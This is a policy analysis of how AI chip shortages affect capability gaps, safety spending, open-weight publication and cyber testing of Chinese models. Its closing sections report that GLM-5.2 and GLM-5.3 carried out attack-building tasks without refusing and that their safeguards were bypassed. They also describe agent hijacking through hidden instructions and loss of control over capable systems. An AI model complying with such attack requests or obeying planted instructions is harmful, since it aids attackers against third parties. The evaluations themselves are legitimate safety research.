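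Even very small training runs gained more than 1.09-fold a year. At 10^15 FLOP, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, or 75.8-fold with rough allowances for better data and a few other changes. Spread over the same eleven years, the measured gain would close a tenfold gap in about twelve years, and the larger one in about six. The 27-year figure would apply only if nobody found another improvement like the Transformer that the follower could use. There may be no such improvement, since there were only two in eleven years, but two events are a poor basis for estimating an annual rate.

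Leaders don't stand still either, and equal improvement on both sides leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. To close it, the follower's effective compute has to grow faster than the leader's:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln(follower's yearly growth ÷ leader's yearly growth)

A follower that improves fourfold a year against the leader's threefold would need eight years.

Leaders also keep buying chips, so a follower that only improves its methods can fall further behind. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, while the follower starts with a tenth as much, gets no new chips, and grows threefold a year through better methods alone. The follower takes 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level, 4.2 years to reach the level the leader will have a year from now, and 6.3 years to reach the level the leader will have two years from now. The delay therefore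 grows from 2.1 years to 3.2 and then 4.3.

A limit that froze a developer's compute would put it further behind every year, even if its methods improved. The American controls haven't frozen the compute of Chinese companies, which have kept adding chips.

### Who gains from efficiency

Better algorithms make existing capabilities available to more people and also let the richest developers build new ones. A dangerous capability can therefore spread widely even if the gap between the richest developers and the rest doesn't narrow.

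A capability that needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today would take 750 H100s more than ten years at a realistic speed. If methods improve threefold a year, in three years the same capability will need a twenty-seventh of the compute, and those chips could reach it in under five months. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6 times a year, they would still need about two and a half years. But the leader can also combine the better methods with far more chips and train a much more capable model.

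For cyberattacks, the falling cost of a given level of capability matters most, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to break into a particular network. The existence of a better model matters little unless the defenders are using it. In a military rivalry, the gap between the two sides matters more, and a side with ten times the compute may keep its advantage however many improvements both sides share. Better algorithms also mean that the leading companies could lose control of their most capable systems sooner.

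### Running a model for longer

A developer can also get more out of a model after training it. Reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can have one attempt the same problem repeatedly. This uses more compute each time the model runs but none in training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. That gain would offset a compute-poor developer's whole disadvantage if the leaders didn't have reasoning models too.

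The figures in Cunningham and colleagues imply that ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point increases the amount of useful work by as much as 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute would. A developer with a tenth of the training compute would therefore need roughly 9 to 90 times as much inference compute to get the same amount of useful work. Only the rough size of these numbers is meaningful, because the underlying estimates come from separate studies that used different tasks and models.

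On those terms, inference is a good substitute for training when someone needs only a few answers. A group looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might pay 90 times the usual price for the search, but a company with millions of users could not afford that. A limit on training operations does nothing to prevent this substitution, while a limit on the number of chips at least slows it.

A weak model also can't do some tasks, however long it runs. Tadepalli objects to economic models in which enough first-year computer science students could match one of the world's best AI researchers, and the same objection applies to copies of a mediocre AI system. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found speedups cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per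 run. Spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

### When AI systems do the research

All the rates above come from periods when people did most of the research, which is changing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. A compute limit might hold for only a short time if AI systems could keep speeding up research without more chips, but it would hold much better if research needs ever more experiments.

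Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop, in which better methods produce more capable models, and those models help to find better methods. The loop keeps accelerating without new chips or people if:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Past data suggest that the return to research is about 1, meaning that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. The estimated effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining term, the effect of capability on research productivity, therefore has to exceed 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

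Cunningham and colleagues have little evidence on how much better models raise engineers' productivity. As Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its engineers went from no clear benefit to reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the gain. On this evidence, the loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement was not yet sustaining itself, but it has been getting stronger.

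Tadepalli's model is less reassuring. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks, and acceleration requires both to rise fast enough. If AI systems learn to do more tasks but don't become more efficient, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more work. If they only become more efficient, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research.

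Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Progress kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips in 49 per cent of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Progress kept accelerating in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency improvement and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

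The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, a serious omission when the question is whether a shortage of compute can hold research back. A thousand AI researchers might produce a year's worth of ideas overnight, but someone still has to train models to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues mention one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments, but its results were inconclusive. AI researchers also run on the same chips that experiments need. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

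Whether better algorithms cancel a limit on computing power also depends heavily on whether the methods that AI systems find would work in small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute were frozen, capability would stop rising however good the methods became.

But they also suggest that researchers may have favoured methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. Under a lasting limit, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic groups already do. This is a good objection to relying on past data, because the leading companies' compute grew constantly in the years those data cover. Nobody has yet seen what a frontier developer would invent after several years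 without new chips.

Automated research probably favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to use more copies of better models to do their research, which could widen their lead even if the compute gap stayed the same.

Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could focus on efficiency research. On the central estimates, cutting the return to this research by about 6 per cent would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the model. The cut is small only because the central estimate is barely above the threshold, and the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high. Enforcing limits on efficiency research would also be much harder than monitoring large data centres, because about half of the improvements on Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s, which fit in a single server.

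## How shortage shifts effort between speed and safety

Better algorithms let developers do more with limited computing power, but developers still have to divide it between capability research and safety work. If they respond to a shortage by cutting safety work the most, their models may arrive later but be more dangerous.

Suppose a firm uses 70 units of computing power for speed and 30 for safety, then loses 40 units. If it cuts both in proportion, it has 42 units left for speed and 18 for safety. But if it thinks it must keep 50 for speed to keep up with its rivals, it has only 10 left for safety, a cut of 67 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for speed.

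The pressure on a firm that is short of computing power depends partly on whether its rivals are short too. If every firm loses 40 per cent of its computing power, the rivals also slow down, and the firm can cut speed without falling behind. An export control restricts only one side of the race, so the firms it targets have more reason to prioritise speed over safety.

### More resources can raise or lower the risk

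*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

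In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives if few firms are racing, but raises that risk if many are. The effect reverses when there are so many firms that each expects to lose rather than gain from AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm in this position still races because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit it regardless, so it may as well try to win.

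A shortage therefore delays AGI in either case, but with few firms it also makes AGI more dangerous when it comes.

The change probably comes from how each firm feels about waiting. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants it soon. When resources are plentiful, AGI will come soon anyway, so extra speed is worth less and the firm can put more effort into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would rather delay it, so it has a reason to go slowly. But if its rivals have plenty of resources, they will build AGI soon whatever it does, and going slowly achieves little.

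The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that resources spent on safety must come out of speed, so safety work never makes a product better or quicker to release. Another is that firms choose once and can't react to each other, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Reactions can matter a lot. In a model from their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms that can see each other stop won't push capability past a certain point if the risk is high enough, because each knows that the other will stop too.

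Nobody knows which side of the threshold the AI industry is on. Some chief executives warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it, which is how firms above the threshold would behave. But they might also behave this way because they trust their own company more than its rivals. If the industry is above the threshold, a shortage would delay AGI and make it safer.

The risk also depends on the number of firms. When an industry's resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed and the risk goes up. A shortage that drove some firms out of business might lower the risk, even if the survivors spent less on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

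Other models give different results for competition. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), extra players make a race less reckless, because all the players end up equally active and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms release AI too early, to gain the advantage of being first, or too late, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experience. Polborn worked on both of the models that give conflicting results for extra players, so the difference comes from the assumptions, and it would be unwise to base a chip policy on either model alone.

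### Whether better models are harder to make safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when computing power gets more expensive. They assume that:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a firm with a safety of 9 avoids disaster nine times in ten. A and B are constants. The exponents β and α measure how much performance and safety, respectively, improve with more compute, and θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

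If a firm multiplies both of its budgets by c, its safety changes by a factor of:

c^(α − θβ)

If θ is greater than α ÷ β, a firm that cuts its capability and safety budgets by the same proportion becomes safer, because losing capability improves safety more than the smaller safety budget reduces it. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether higher compute prices make a race between identical firms safer.

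The firm that lost 40 of its 100 units shows how much θ matters. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that the firm had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster before the shortage. Its chance afterwards would be:

| θ | Equal cuts (42 speed, 18 safety) | Speed protected (50 speed, 10 safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.2% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 12.1% |

Equal cuts can make the firm safer or more dangerous. Protecting speed makes it more dangerous in every row, and only a θ above about 3.3 would reverse that.

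There are no good estimates of θ. Safety improves steadily with compute on some tests, but researchers have studied this far less than performance. θ could even be negative in some markets. Few people would buy a self-driving car that kept crashing, so a carmaker can't sell performance without safety.

Jensen and colleagues also let the price of compute differ between firms. If one firm gets it cheaply enough, the others can no longer compete, and that firm can be very careful without being overtaken. A smaller subsidy can backfire by narrowing the gap between firms, which encourages them to be less careful. This is probably the best theoretical argument that export controls improve safety, since they make compute more expensive for the follower and widen the leader's advantage. But each American company has American rivals that are rarely more than a few months behind it, and export controls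 don't widen that lead.

### Whether safety needs resources or time

A shortage looks much better in models where safety depends on time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, safety advances at a fixed rate, and firms choose only how fast to develop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states racing to deploy AGI and assumes that AGI is more likely to be safe the longer a state spends on safety research before deploying it. In such models, a shortage that slows development gives safety work more time without slowing it down.

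*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the economic model described earlier to three competing companies. At full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe along the way at 75 per cent, the upper end of the range considered. In the model, safety knowledge depends on the share of its compute that a company gives to safety research, regardless of how much compute it has.

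If a shortage halved every company's compute but they kept dividing it in the same way, Gan's equations imply that the period would last about 22 months and that the companies would learn as much about safety each month as before. The probability of catastrophe would therefore fall. If safety research needs large experiments, however, halving the compute would slow it too, and some or all of that benefit would disappear. Models that reach different conclusions about shortage often differ in whether they treat compute or time as the limit on safety research.

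Gan also calculates how much a company has to gain from a delay before it will accept one. An extra month must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they dislike waiting. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 33 times as high for three racing companies as it would be under a common rule. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula, so a shortage that affects everyone equally doesn't change the threshold.

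In the main version of this model, each company puts 11 per cent of its compute into capability research when two are racing, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent when there are four. The safety share stays fixed at 5 per cent, so the extra compute is taken from customers, who get nothing when four companies race. A real company would run out of money long before that, but it can make customers bear part of a shortage, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking new subscriptions. Outsiders could see that cut, but they could not easily see a cut in safety research.

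Governments could require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. In Gan's model, requiring every company to use 25 per cent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research.

### How people behave when they fall behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a race and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

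Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The odds that a player would choose unsafe development nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so. Falling behind, the effect named in the paper's title, also seemed to make players less careful, but the evidence for this is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It applied when both players had just chosen safety, whereas players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

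The experiment differs importantly from an AI race because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. No player was short of resources, either. The experiment gives some reason to expect a company to copy a rival's carelessness, and a little reason to worry about a shortage that leaves a company behind its rivals.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more intelligent than people. This was an unusually large public commitment to safety research, and it gives outsiders a rare chance to see what happens to such work inside a leading company.

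The team never got anything close to 20 per cent, according to all the sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). One of them said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the figure, so it could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The team's actual share was about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

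Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of the company's computing power might have become very small. If the promise meant 5 per cent a year of OpenAI's July 2023 computing power, and the company's total doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

OpenAI seems to have broken the promise more because of its priorities than because of a shortage. Leading companies were adding chips quickly in those years, so OpenAI could have given the team its share and still had more for everything else than before. But a company in a race can always find another use for its chips, and that may feel like a shortage to its managers. The episode is evidence against the hopeful part of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, in which firms with few rivals use extra resources to become safer. It also suggests that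 relieving a shortage won't improve safety much unless somebody sets aside a measurable amount of resources for it.

### What testing costs

Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs far less than training one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that do such tests, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million. It allows another $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work itself. It predicted that GPT-6, then unreleased, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At those figures, OpenAI's own testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

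On these figures, a leading company can't blame a shortage of chips or money for poor testing. People at AI companies told the post's author that the full cost of testing would be about ten times higher, or 1 per cent of the cost of training, mostly because of staff, complexity and delay. That is still small, but the delay may matter more to a company than the money. In Gan's model, a month's head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, so a company that spends an extra month on tests gives up an advantage worth far more than the chips used for testing.

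The blog post's figure of a thousandth of compute also covers only testing. Making a model safe would take much more computing power than finding out that it is dangerous, and nobody knows how much. Gan's scenario gives safety research 5 per cent of compute, 50 times the blog post's share for testing.

Smaller developers would also find testing harder to afford, because its cost doesn't shrink in proportion to their budgets. Testing that costs $25 million would equal 1 per cent of the cost of a $2.5 billion training run, but 10 per cent of a $250 million one. A developer could save money by using published tests, but if its models are only a few months behind the best, it still needs to check for most of the same dangers.

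Independent testers face a shortage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that good tests of models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build, because bigger tests use more computing power and some need costly materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder version of one popular test would require software flaws that nobody has published. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

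Testers are also short of time and access. Some get days with a new model instead of weeks, and they often share one connection to it, with a cap on usage. AI companies set both limits, and a company that spends billions on training could easily afford to relax them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to keep companies happy because access is voluntary. Chan thinks the short deadlines, the limited access and even the expensive tests all follow from this.

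Testing may also have to start earlier, which would take more time and computing power. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing, before the company releases it.

### Developers that have to keep releasing models

Companies short of money may feel they can't delay a release. For Chinese developers without other income, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, "stalling out is an existential risk", Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar says in the Hindustan Times. Tencent makes plenty of money from other businesses, so it can withstand its delays more easily.

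A developer that needs a release to raise its next round of funding has a reason to skip tests that might delay the release, but there is little direct evidence that Chinese developers have done this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had weak safeguards, but there may have been reasons other than lack of money. Zhipu reportedly held back GLM-5.5 partly to protect it against distillation, despite needing the money. So even a developer under financial pressure may wait for a safeguard that protects its own revenue, and it would probably first drop the safeguards that mainly protect the public.

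American companies need investors too. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk has accused it in court of effectively stealing a charity. In May 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that it could raise the money it needed only by adopting a for-profit structure (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman had an interest in saying so, but advanced AI costs more than donors are likely to give.

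Expensive computing power could weaken safety even at a company that gets all the chips it wants. The more money a company has to raise, the more it owes investors, and the harder it becomes to hold back a product. Tech Brew reports that, according to insiders, OpenAI's charter no longer guides what the company does. Money may not be the whole reason, but a company that needed less of it would find its charter easier to follow.

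### When the whole field ran short

AI researchers have twice lost much of their funding, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on the field for the British government's science funders, and Britain then ended support for AI research at most of its universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, also cut its AI funding in the 1970s, after Congress told it to concentrate on work with direct military use. In the late 1980s the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and DARPA cut its funding again.

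These cuts hit nearly everyone in the field at once. Governments had competed over AI in the 1980s, when Japan's Fifth Generation computer project prompted new programmes in the United States and Britain, but no company believed that a rival was months away from a decisive victory. Researchers who lost their grants therefore had no reason to cut safety work to keep up their speed, and they had hardly any to cut, because their systems could do so little.

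The AI winters are better evidence about delay, but even that evidence is weaker than it seems. Funders cut AI largely because results were disappointing, so progress might have been slow even with more money. Some important work also continued on small budgets. In 1986, for example, researchers popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains nearly all neural networks. Computers kept getting faster and cheaper throughout because other industries wanted them, so AI researchers could later use that computing power without having paid to develop it.

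A collapse in AI funding today would also hit the whole field, but powerful models would stay in use. The surviving companies would still be racing each other, with less money to spend on safety.

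## Why developers short of computing power publish their models

Developers short of chips can also publish their models' weights, the parameters learned in training, so that any company with enough chips can run the models for customers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are all short of chips and have published most of their strongest models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best ones private. If the shortage is why they publish, chip controls may delay Chinese models by a few months but also make them much harder to control once they are released.

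### Borrowing other companies' chips

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and had to pause new subscriptions three days later, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). It published the weights on 27 July. By August more than ten other companies were selling access to the model, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Several of them, including the American companies Together AI and DigitalOcean, run it on their own chips and pay the running costs. Mint had pointed out this advantage a year earlier, noting that a New York company hosting DeepSeek's models has no trouble getting the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek itself may struggle to get.

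Moonshot wants a share of the money other companies make by selling access to Kimi K3. The model's licence lets an organisation use it internally for free, but a company that sells access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year must first make a deal with Moonshot, as Webster and Xu explain in *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they would earn from the model, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage in August.

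A shortage of chips can make publishing a model more profitable than keeping it private. Suppose 500 customers would each pay $100 for a model, serving each one costs $60, and the developer has chips for only 100 of them. If it keeps the model private, it earns $4,000. If it publishes the model and collects 30 per cent of what the other 400 customers pay outside hosts, it earns another $12,000, for a total of $16,000. With enough chips for everyone, it would earn $20,000 by keeping the model private and would have little reason to publish.

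A shortage of money can have the same effect. If serving each customer cost $80, the developer would earn more from its 30 per cent than from serving them itself, however many chips it had. Chinese developers charge so little that their losses can grow with every new user, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*.

However, a developer can use another company's chips without publishing its model. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's private models from its own cloud, and customers can't download them. A chip shortage therefore explains why Moonshot wants outside hosts better than it explains why Moonshot publishes its weights.

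Private deals may have been hard for a Chinese start-up to get. Reuters notes that an agreement with one of the American cloud giants could be the first big one of its kind. Hosts could offer Moonshot's earlier Kimi models without asking permission. Webster and Xu think Moonshot "almost surely needs other providers to meet demand". They add that the new licence makes Moonshot easier to regulate, because the American government could forbid a contract more easily than a download.

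### Users and outside improvements

Publishing also brings attention. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model private, and the response was so poor that it decided to publish later ones, according to Webster and Xu. Publishing can also reach customers who refuse to send sensitive data to a Chinese company but will run a Chinese model on their own computers.

Outsiders also improve the models they download. By January 2026, developers had made 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 versions that outsiders had adapted. In every size class, the best of the adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones on standard tests.

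The advantage shrank as models grew, so a model as large as Kimi K3 probably gains less. The comparison also makes the adapted versions look slightly better than they are, because with so many of them, some will score well by luck or because somebody tuned them for the test.

### Copying around American policy events

Jin and colleagues also looked for signs that American restrictions push Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project (a "repository") that someone makes to use or change it. They examined the five weeks around each of four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which funded chipmaking in the United States, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared each week's forks with those in the week before the event, and language-model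 repositories with other repositories.

Forks of language-model repositories rose by an average of 0.143 per repository per week in the group linked to China, or about one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks. They rose by 0.012 in the group linked to the United States. The two groups differed most around the events that directly restricted chips, as expected if the restrictions mattered.

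However, the researchers inferred each person's country from the time of day, counting forks in hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If those hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" hours include the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

It also covers three-quarters of the day. If people made forks at an even rate around the clock, and the rate rose by the same percentage everywhere, the Chinese figure would still be three times the American one. The actual ratio is about twelve, so the unequal hours alone probably don't explain the result, but they make the two figures hard to compare.

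Other events could have caused some of the rise. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's chip controls, and programmers would have wanted to copy it even without the controls. Comparing language-model repositories with others doesn't remove this problem, because an exciting new model like V3 mainly increases interest in language models.

Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association, and their study's design can't establish more than that. Forks also reflect people adopting open projects, not companies deciding to publish them. The study somewhat supports the idea that restrictions make open models more attractive to Chinese programmers, but it hardly tests whether a chip shortage made Moonshot or DeepSeek publish their models.

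The same researchers found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese work on saving compute grew relative to American work. They counted papers, though, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly in general.

### Other reasons to publish

The Chinese government favoured openness before Washington restricted AI chips. Jin and colleagues trace the policy back to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 made open-source software part of China's national digital strategy. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls publishing weights a state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment.

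ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* disagrees about the money, reporting in April 2026 that officials praised open source but didn't fund it. The policy is old enough to be a rival explanation for open models, but praise in a five-year plan doesn't give developers money to buy chips. The policy and the shortage of computing power also overlap as explanations, because Beijing supports open source partly to depend less on foreign technology.

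Publishing can also make commercial sense for a company with plenty of chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models themselves also need cloud computing, which Alibaba sells, for larger jobs. Free models also make it harder for American companies to profit from their huge spending on data centres, as Thorbecke argues in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*. A company whose model isn't the best may attract more interest by giving it away than by charging for it.

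Rich American companies publish models too, so a shortage of computing power isn't the only reason to publish. But these companies tend to hold back their best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Chinese companies with large cloud businesses have often done the same. Tencent and Baidu sell access to their flagship language models through their own services. Alibaba began keeping its strongest models private with Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and released three private models within three days in spring 2026, as Jordamøn reports. This fits the shortage explanation fairly well, since these companies are better able than Moonshot to serve their own customers.

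But scarcity can also push a developer to stop publishing. Zhipu has no comparable cloud business, yet it kept its GLM-5-Turbo model private in 2026. ChinaTalk attributes both Alibaba's and Zhipu's decisions to their need for revenue. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. A developer short of chips may want other companies to host its model, but a shortage of money may make it unwilling to lose customers to them.

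The move towards private models has partly reversed. In July 2026 Alibaba promised to publish Qwen3.8, its first open flagship model for some time, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*. Reuters reported that by August Alibaba was seeking a share of the revenue from large users of its new open model. Such terms let a developer publish a model and still charge the companies that profit most from it.

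The chip shortage probably gives developers a reason to publish their models, especially if they have no cloud business, but most of their other reasons would remain if the shortage ended.

### What publication gives away

The company behind a private model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model. All of this depends on controlling access. Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Anyone can keep a copy and run it without monitoring. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

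A large model's size offers some protection against misuse. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory needs about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That rules out someone with a home computer, but not a criminal group that can rent a few servers.

Some open models are also cheap to run. The British institute estimated that one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

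Giving up control also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data anywhere, and the developer can't later change or withdraw that copy. Thorbecke notes that university laboratories in developing countries and Singapore's government use Qwen models.

Open weights help safety researchers too. Some research requires direct access to a model's parameters, and government testers don't need a company's permission to examine a published model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled.

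Developers can also try to make a published model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked for open models of proteins, but that further training might restore the missing abilities.

### The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Zhipu published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Its cyber skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. CAISI also compared it with two stronger American models, again with some of their safeguards switched off:

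| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: computer security puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA: difficult science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 was close to the American models on science questions but far behind them on attacks.

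A few weeks later, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models scored 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best American models completed the simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, while Kimi K3 completed it in one. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the others because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

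CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards to be mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get round its refusals. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. (CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.)

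GLM-5.2 also seemed better than other open models at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent. This resistance protects the model's users, but it doesn't stop a user who wants to attack someone else.

### A shortage or a choice?

The two governments' testers reported Kimi K3's weak safeguards on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so publication didn't cause the weakness. On 23 July Moonshot still controlled access to the model and could have blocked requests for help with attacks.

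A lack of chips doesn't seem to explain much either. Zhipu was short of them too, yet its GLM-5.2 refused more than other Chinese models did. Zhipu also made time for safety testing despite the pressure it was under. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in August it held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners tested it.

The delay seems to have achieved little. In later tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 refused none of the attack tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, found that fairly simple methods could bypass the model's safeguards.

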